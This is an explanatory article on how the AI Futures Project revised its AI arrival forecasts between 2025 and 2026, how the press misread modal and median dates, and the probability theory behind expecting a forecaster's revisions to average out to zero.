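# Revising AI timelines in both directions: when a forecaster deserves criticism, and how to avoid anchoring on past projections

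## AI arrival forecasts and the revisions that drew criticism

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, most often the point at which machines match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Companies, governments and researchers who want to prepare need some idea of when to expect it. Nobody can score a timeline until the milestone arrives or clearly fails to arrive as forecast, so until then readers judge forecasters by how they revise their dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. Several newspapers presented the first change as a retreat. The group replied that journalists had misread its numbers, and when it moved the dates earlier, it reminded readers that it had promised to revise in both directions.

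### What a single date leaves out

A full timeline is a probability distribution. It spreads the forecaster's belief over all the dates on which the milestone might arrive, and it may reserve a share for "never". People rarely quote the whole distribution. They quote one number from it, and there are several to choose from. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 assigns these chances to the year of arrival:

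| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2027. The *median* is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. The cumulative probability is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. The *mean* is the probability-weighted average of the years, about 2034. All three describe the same belief, but they differ because the milestone cannot arrive before today and could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Moving the last tenth of the probability from 2060 to 2100 would make the mean four years later without changing the mode or the median, which is a good reason to prefer medians for dates.

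A modal year is a weaker claim than it seems. The forecaster in the example names 2027 as the most likely year but puts a 70% probability on arrival after 2027. A reader who takes "2027" as a flat prediction will therefore call this forecaster wrong seven times out of ten, even if every probability in the table is exactly right.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and the scenario was their best guess at what that would look like. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and they go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* calls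 this an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues gave predictive accuracy as their goal, and they included dates and quantities that readers could later check because they thought most claims about the future were too vague to be useful.

The year in the title was the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single year he thought most likely. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, explained at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and also, Alexander admitted, because "it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander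 suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, with about four futures in five going more slowly. That is consistent with 2027 being the mode. In the invented table above, arrival by the end of 2027 covers only the fastest 30% of outcomes but still includes the most likely year.

In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the forecasters wrote that the scenario was close to most of the team's modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. A reader objected that a story written by asking "what is most likely to happen next?" at every step will run too fast. Each step has a most likely duration but could take longer, so a story that uses only the most likely durations contains no delays, although over many steps some delays are almost certain. The forecaster answered that by "mode" he meant the most likely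 calendar year for the milestone, which differs from the end point of such a story. The objection still matters for anyone who reads the scenario as a schedule.

On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. A footnote had included the point about medians since publication. Most people who know the scenario only by its title have probably not seen the note or the footnote.

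### The milestones

Arrival dates mean nothing without a statement of what arrives, and the group forecasts several things. In rough order of difficulty they are:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI |
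| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the group's charts call this AGI, for artificial general intelligence |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The April 2025 forecasts used another coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder, which is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach. The forecasters disagree about whether these stages would come months or years apart.

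### Eight years of medians

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is the fullest account of how the forecasters' views have moved. In it, Eli Lifland, the group's other main forecaster, collected his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, with quotations for many of them. The last row of the table below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

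| When forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 / January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July / August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
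| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Until the start of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had only revised their forecasts to earlier dates. Kokotajlo cut more than forty years off his median between 2018 and the end of 2022, including a final two years when he joined OpenAI, and then left it unchanged for two years. Lifland's first forecast was for a much later date, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines. He then moved it earlier five times in a row, and wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The two medians were more than twenty years apart at the end of 2022 and three years apart in April 2025.

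Both forecasters then moved their dates later. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, in which they estimated when AI would max out a research benchmark and then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. He suspected that he found it convincing because a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had already shifted his intuitions. Lifland followed in July 2025, after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

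In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was about two and a half years away; a year later, it was about five years away. This was a real change in his forecast, because pushing the date back only as time passed would have kept it the same distance away.

The older entries are less reliable than the newer ones. Lifland inferred the "2070" for 2018 from Kokotajlo's forecast, on the forecasting site Metaculus, of a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The "2050" for early 2020 comes from a 40% chance on a similar question. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. Lifland also writes that he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his forecast in January 2024 and again in the middle of that year. The record therefore supports the overall pattern (timelines shortened for years, lengthened in 2025, then shortened again)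 much better than any single early change.

### "What changed?"

In the months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo said online that he now put 50% on AGI by the end of 2028, and that his timeline had lengthened by about a year in the past year. Readers noticed the change before newspapers did. One asked what could have changed so quickly, another asked whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions, and a third worried that the team had deliberately picked a frightening date and was crying wolf. Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. The team had finished its draft in December 2024, and his view changed during the months of editing before publication. A footnote on the front page had said that the medians were longer.

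This is an adequate answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it is also an admission that by the day of publication the lead author's median was already a year later than the date in the title, and that the team had decided rewriting the story was not worth the effort.

The larger wave of criticism came in January 2026. At the end of December, the AI Futures Project had released a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), and announced that it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before fully automating it. The Guardian ran the news under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror also ran the story, and Inc's headline said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would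 end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline.

The Irish Examiner's story *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was more careful in its text than in its headline. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. But its opening sentence described him as rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". The story contrasted the earlier date of 2027 for autonomous coding with "the early 2030s" in the new forecast, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. These dates appeared alongside a comment from Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert, that many other people had pushed their timelines out over the past year.

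### The group's correction

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the articles. Several implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, which they never were. The articles also compared the old number, 2027, which was a mode, with the model's output using "median parameters", which is neither a mode nor quite a median.

A forecasting model of this sort has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI abilities are growing now. A forecaster can set every input to its median value and run the model once, or run it thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range, and take the median of the resulting dates. The two methods can give quite different answers. For example, if a milestone needs two independent ingredients, each with an even chance of being ready by 2030, the single run with median inputs gives 2030. But the chance that both are ready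 by then is only one in four, so the true median is later. In other models, the true median is earlier than the date from the single run.

The group records forecasters' own views separately from both outputs, as "all-things-considered" forecasts in which each person adjusts the model's result for whatever the model omits. In January 2026 Lifland placed his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought progress after coding was automated would be faster than the model projected.

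The journalists also mistook Lifland's results for those of Kokotajlo, whose dates are years earlier. The group's website displayed results from Lifland's inputs by default, and an explanation at the top left identified the inputs as Lifland's. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved back around two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035. Readers who took "2027, now 2034" from the newspapers had the direction right but thought the shift was far larger than it was for either man. The forecasters accept part of the blame for the confusion, since they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The comparison they presented in December, between two versions of a model, also showed a larger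 change than the one in their own beliefs.

### April and August 2026: earlier again

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's scenario with events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The scenario has 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period would last about 32 months, which puts the beginning of the intelligence explosion in late 2027 and its end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat slower progress than this because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow. The 65% figure averages over groups of predictions; averaging over single predictions gave 75% or 84%, but they thought that method was worse.

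Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved the medians earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Much of the reason was new measurements from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. New models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, and METR had revised its method in a way that made the trend look faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought the horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimates four months, and Lifland four and a half. If the doubling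 time stays constant, shortening it from five and a half months to four cuts the wait for any fixed target by more than a quarter.

Kokotajlo also changed the target. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He lowered the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut equals about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling it removes a little over six months from the forecast. That is a sizeable part of the whole revision, and it rests on one person's judgement of a new product. Using such a judgement is reasonable, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measured trend, and an explanation of why the date moved should separate the two.

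The August revision was smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as slightly shorter and their evidence as better. Their forecasts for the Automated Coder show how much a median can hide:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
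| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of them thought there was a one-in-ten chance within a year. Lifland's upper figure is more than forty years after his median, while his lower figure is less than three years before it.

The August forecast drew on three methods where the old one had used time horizons alone. The new methods extrapolate the revenue of AI companies and the "uplift" that AI gives to programmers, meaning the factor by which it speeds up their work. In its simplest form the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is U today and must reach V for an Automated Coder, and the doubling time is d, then the wait is

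d × log₂[(V − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, until May 2028. His final median was half a year earlier, after he also considered the fuller model and the other methods.

The formula's result also varies widely with the estimate of AI's present uplift, even if forecasters agree about the future. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey. An uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months, until autumn 2027, while 1.2 gives 33 months, until spring 2029.

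Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the three methods agreed, and this made him somewhat more confident. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. Although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his numbers. When a reader pointed out that the two men's predictions had not moved closer together, the reply was that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

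### November 2026: "2027 after all"

A much bigger revision came less than three months later. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, had given the researcher milestone only an even chance before 2029. Lifland's median for it moved from about 2030 to 2027.

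The forecasters make their prediction conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post they call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments followed that advice and 2027 passed without the milestone, the forecast would not have failed. The forecasters also warn that they wrote in a hurry and that the modelling may contain errors, though they think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

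The biggest source of evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They combined scores on many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers, into one index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure a guess.

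Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone (four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). The *AI 2027* scenario reaches that level five months later, so on this measure actual progress had moved ahead of the scenario after trailing it since publication. The result also counted against the group's model, which had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the set.

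The forecasters then tried several extrapolations:

- If Anthropic's recent pace simply continues, and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) improves in step, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives between July and the end of 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report for their own work gives the middle of 2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
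- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match an estimate for May 2026 as well makes the date later.

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company, and some on its employees' reports of their own productivity. The February date is weaker still because it comes from a small and unusual part of a model that the new evidence had just shown to be wrong. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

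### Replies to the November forecast

Outsiders could not verify the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted it as proprietary, and that some critics doubted whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed herself, agreed with the sceptics that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

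Karthik Tadepalli made the most detailed objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them over the next two weeks. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training* as a main cause of the acceleration, but it had not ruled out growth in the computing power used for *experiments*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution did not change.

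Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported working up to twelve times faster with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he suspects the researchers would deny this. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the answer is weaker evidence against Anthropic's figures than it first appears. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than 1.3 times.

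His other main point is that the METR report is evidence about only one milestone, AI doing AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may come soon but deny that superintelligence must quickly follow, because progress in other fields needs data and experience that research inside an AI company does not supply. The report contains no evidence on that question, so it gives them little reason to revise their dates for TED-AI.

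In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that figures on actual work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world task lengths grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail. His evidence and METR's therefore come from different firms and may both be right.

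Other readers accepted the direction of the revision but disputed its size or timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He criticized the revision more harshly for coming late. He had noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report. He thought anyone astonished by the report had not been paying attention.

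The summary attached to a 凤凰网 article, whose headline translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved five months earlier. It had moved by a year or more; five months was the distance between METR's estimate and the *AI 2027* scenario. Journalists had made the same mistake in January, when they took the scenario's date for the authors' median and so overstated a delay.

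### Which dates belong to the same series

Two different forecast dates show that a forecaster changed their mind only if the same person gave both for the same milestone, using the same statistic and assumptions. Few of the comparisons people make meet these conditions.

| Earlier figure | Later figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, modal year in *AI 2027* | 2034 for superintelligence, January 2026 press | No. The statistic and the source of the inputs both differ |
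| Kokotajlo's AGI median, 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | Yes |
| Lifland's Superhuman Coder median, 2030 (April 2025) | Automated Coder median, early 2032 (January 2026) | Nearly. The later milestone is easier, so the true delay is larger than it looks |
| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median, late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Yes |
| The same, mid-2028 (April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) | Nearly. The assumption about slowdowns became explicit in between |
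| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median, November 2027 (August 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (November 2026) | No. These are different milestones |
| Kokotajlo's even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | Yes |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admitted that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. From August 2026, every date assumes that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Removing possible delays can only make a date earlier, so some of the change in the dates since the spring may reflect the new wording, though probably not much, because the forecasters say they had hardly thought about the matter before.

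Forecasts of 2027 have meant different things at different times. In April 2025, 2027 was the most likely single year for a forecaster who put the chance of arrival by then below 50%. In the November 2026 update, every author thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The November post's title, which ends in "2027 After All", can mislead because it sounds like a return to an earlier belief. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 and Lifland's for AGI was 2031. One of the two versions of the forecasting model that the group published with the scenario did give a median of 2027, but for the Superhuman Coder, an easier milestone.

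## Why a rational forecaster's revisions should average out to zero

A theorem of probability supports the AI Futures Project's promise to revise in both directions. If a forecaster can already tell which way the next evidence will move her forecast, she has information she isn't using and should revise now. Once she has, her possible future revisions, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is, average out to zero.

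### The proof

The theorem is about *credences*, the probabilities that a person assigns to claims. Write P(H) for the credence in a claim H, such as "AGI arrives by 2030", and P(H | E) for the credence in H on the supposition that some evidence E turns up. Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Evidence therefore favours H when it is more probable if H is true than it is overall. A forecaster who sees E and adopts P(H | E) as her new credence is *conditioning* on E. The proof takes three lines:

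1. P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E), because the evidence either turns up or does not.
2. P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), by the definition of conditional probability, and likewise for not-E.
3. Therefore P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

In the last line, the left side is today's credence, and the right side is the average of the two credences the forecaster may hold tomorrow, weighted by the probability she now assigns to each. With more than two possible observations, the sum has more terms but the proof is the same. The average depends on the size of each revision as well as its direction, so a probable small revision one way can offset an improbable large one the other way.

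The same reasoning applies to the mean arrival date but not to the median, which is what most forecasters publish. For example, someone who puts 60% on 2027 and 40% on 2050 has a median of 2027, which can only stay there or move later.

### A forecast that starts at 40%

Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2030 is 0.40, and each year brings a sign of either fast or slow progress. A fast sign has probability 0.7 if AGI will come by 2030 and 0.3 if it will not. Then:

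- P(fast) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- P(AGI | fast) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61
- P(AGI | slow) = 0.12 / 0.54 ≈ 0.22

A fast sign raises her credence by 21 points and a slow one lowers it by 18, but the slow sign is slightly more likely, so her expected credence is still 0.46 × 0.61 + 0.54 × 0.22 = 0.40.

Now add a second year, and assume that the two signs are independent once the truth about 2030 is fixed.

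| First sign | Second sign | Probability | Credence after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 25% | 0.78 |
| Fast | Slow | 21% | 0.40 |
| Slow | Fast | 21% | 0.40 |
| Slow | Slow | 33% | 0.11 |

The final credences again average 0.40. A fast sign followed by a slow one returns the forecaster to her starting credence, because the first multiplies her odds by 7/3 and the second by 3/7. She reverses direction in the two middle rows, which have a combined probability of 42%, even though her probabilities are correct by construction and she makes no mistake in using them. Her chance of at least one reversal is 63% over three years and 75% over four.

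The revisions average out to zero across all the futures she considers possible, but she will live through only one of them. A third of the time she sees two slow signs and ends at 0.11, with no rise to offset the fall. A rise also doesn't mean that a fall is due. After a fast first year, a second fast sign is more likely than not (54%), because the first one made AGI by 2030 more probable. The expected revision is still zero, since a slow sign would now lower her forecast by 21 points, while a fast one would raise it by only about 17.

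Somebody who knew the outcome could predict her revisions better than she can. If AGI arrives by 2030, her credence after one sign will average 0.49, and if it does not, 0.34. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that whatever a hypothesis gains on average when it is true, it must lose when its rival is true. Critics who look back from a known outcome will therefore tend to find a drift towards the truth, even in the record of a forecaster who could not have foreseen it.

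### Where the result comes from

Probabilists call a sequence a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Foster and Stine (2021) point out in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that the first example of a martingale in Joseph Doob's 1953 textbook is the expected value of one fixed quantity as information about it accumulates. An ideal forecast is a martingale of this kind, so its successive changes have a mean of zero and do not correlate with one another. If past revisions help to predict the next one, the forecast is flawed.

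Revisions should average out to zero only when the forecasts are about the same fixed target. Most things people forecast are not martingales, and Foster and Stine use the example of a series that tends to return to its average. After an unusually high value, the series will probably fall. A good forecast of its value on a particular future date already allows for that fall, so there is no reason to expect the forecast to fall too. Likewise, AI progress may follow a steady, predictable trend without giving anyone a reason to expect the probability of AGI by 2030 to rise.

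Philosophers know the idea as the *reflection principle*. Bas van Fraassen first argued for it in "Belief and the Will", which came before his 1995 paper on the subject. In its original form, the principle requires that if a person supposes she will later have credence r in H, her current credence in H under that supposition should be r. For example, if she supposes that her credence will be 0.61 next year, her credence under that supposition should already be 0.61. Averaging over all the values r might take gives the martingale property.

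Statisticians know this result as the law of total expectation, according to LessWrong's reference entry, but on LessWrong it is usually called "conservation of expected evidence". Yudkowsky (2007) introduced that phrase in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with a story from the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote in 1631 that the courts took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches pretend to be good. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Inferring guilt from virtue or from vice may sound plausible to someone who hears of only one trial, but both inferences cannot be right, because if virtue raises the probability of guilt, vice must lower it. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can honestly set out to confirm a theory, since a search that could raise one's confidence must also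 be able to lower it.

A forecaster makes the same mistake as Spee's judges if they treat a dramatic new model as evidence that AGI is near and also treat a quiet year as evidence that companies are hiding something dramatic.

### What the proof takes for granted

The first line of the proof assumes that the forecaster's credences obey the laws of probability. The usual argument that they should is that she would otherwise accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Suppose her credence that AGI will arrive by 2030 is 0.40 and her credence that it won't is 0.70. She will then consider $1.10 a fair price for two tickets, one that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she will lose $0.10. Real people find coherence hard because it involves so many probabilities. Vovk (2024) points out in *The diachronic Bayesian*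 that the number needed for a full forecast grows exponentially with the number of observations. Covering every possible sequence of twenty yes-or-no signs would take more than a million probabilities.

The rule assumes that the forecaster will not forget what she has learned. Suppose she has seen a fast sign and her credence is 0.61, but there is an even chance that she will forget the sign and return to 0.40. Her expected later credence is about 0.50, so she can foresee a fall of about ten points, but she should not lower her credence today. Most early objections to the reflection principle were of this kind. van Fraassen compares them to the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement and had his men tie him to the mast. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) reports that David Christensen and others rejected the principle because they found such consequences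 unpalatable. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, avoids these consequences by reading the principle more modestly, as being about learning and other favourable changes of belief. On this reading, a person defers to a later self who knows more, but need not defer to one who has merely forgotten or lost her judgement.

*Conditioning.* The forecaster must move to the credences that Bayes's rule prescribes. A forecaster who accepts signs of fast progress at full strength but discounts signs of slow progress might move from 0.40 to 0.61 after a fast sign, but only to 0.30 after a slow one. His later credence then averages 0.44, and anyone who knows his habits can profit from the difference. A bettor buys a ticket from him for 40 cents, his own price, that pays $1 if AGI comes by 2030. The bettor also buys a second ticket that pays 31 cents if this year's sign is slow,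 for 17 cents, which the forecaster also considers fair. After a fast sign, the bettor sells the first ticket back for 61 cents. After a slow sign, he sells it back for 30 cents and collects 31 on the second. Either way he has spent 57 cents and received 61, so he is certain to make 4 cents, which matches the predictable rise in the forecaster's average credence from 0.40 to 0.44.

The theorem assumes a forecaster with unlimited reasoning power, who updates by conditioning and so changes her credences only when new observations come in. But people also change their minds by thinking longer about what they already knew. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1967 that the rule of conditioning ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, and Vovk adds that a forecaster with limited computing resources may keep processing old information and obtain new probabilities for the same events.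 Much AI forecasting involves this kind of revision. Part of Lifland's move to later dates in July 2025 came from corrections to the group's model, which did not depend on anything new happening in AI. The theorem does not strictly cover such revisions, but the reasoning behind it still applies. A forecaster who expects a check of her spreadsheet to move the date later has a reason to move it later before she checks.

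### Evidence that is hard to read

The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows what she has learned. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, denies that rational people always do, and he uses this to build the most developed case that predictable changes of mind can be rational. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) begins by showing how ordinary such changes are. Dorst could foresee that a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that one by Thomas Piketty would make him less so. In 1961, when the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard, he had no opinion on a distinction that most Oxford students accepted and most Harvard students rejected. He could have foreseen that his opinion would depend on which university he chose. A forecaster who is about to join an AI company may be in the same position.

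Dorst argues that some of these shifts, usually blamed on irrationality, are rational because the evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin determined whether the string has a solution, so she starts out 50% confident that it does. If she finds "planet", she can be certain, but if she finds nothing, there may be no word or she may be missing something obvious.

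Suppose that she finds half of the words that exist. A standard Bayesian treats "found nothing" as a single observation. In Dorst's version, Haley is also sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, although she can never be sure that she has read this hint correctly. Her credence that a word exists then behaves as follows:

| Case | Probability | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's version |
|---|---|---|---|
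| A word exists and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| A word exists and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

In every row, Haley's credence in the last column is at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's, and in the second row it is more accurate. Yet she can foresee that her credence will rise on average from 0.50 to 0.58. Dorst proves that this result does not depend on these particular numbers. A person *values* an update if, for any decision, she would rather let her updated self make it. Valuing an update is equivalent to satisfying the martingale property when people can always be certain what the rational credence is, but if the evidence is ambiguous, a person can value an update that violates the property.

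He also tested the mechanism on people. Half of the participants got solvable strings when a coin landed heads, and the other half got them when it landed tails. The first group's average credence in heads ended at 57.7% and the second group's at 36.3%. Participants who drew marbles from urns, where the evidence could be weak but was never ambiguous, drifted apart much less. The experiment shows that people's credences shift in a direction the experimenter can predict, but it cannot settle whether the participants were rational.

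Evidence about AI may well be lopsided in this way. A new model that does something no earlier model could do is much easier to interpret than six months without one, which could mean that progress has slowed or that companies are holding releases back. If Dorst is right, a careful forecaster in this position could expect her credence in early AGI to rise gradually.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, traces the ambiguity to Haley's prior beliefs. If the string seems word-like to her, that impression is itself an observation, and she can have prior beliefs about how often it misleads her. Once she does, the drift disappears. Suppose she gets the impression in two thirds of the cases where she misses a real word and in one third of the cases where there is no word. After a failed search, her credence should be 1/2 with the impression and 1/5 without it, and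 her credence averages exactly 0.50 over all cases. The reply accepts that nobody can keep track of so many prior beliefs and that people will break the martingale rule in practice, but it treats each violation as a sign that their reasoning has fallen short.

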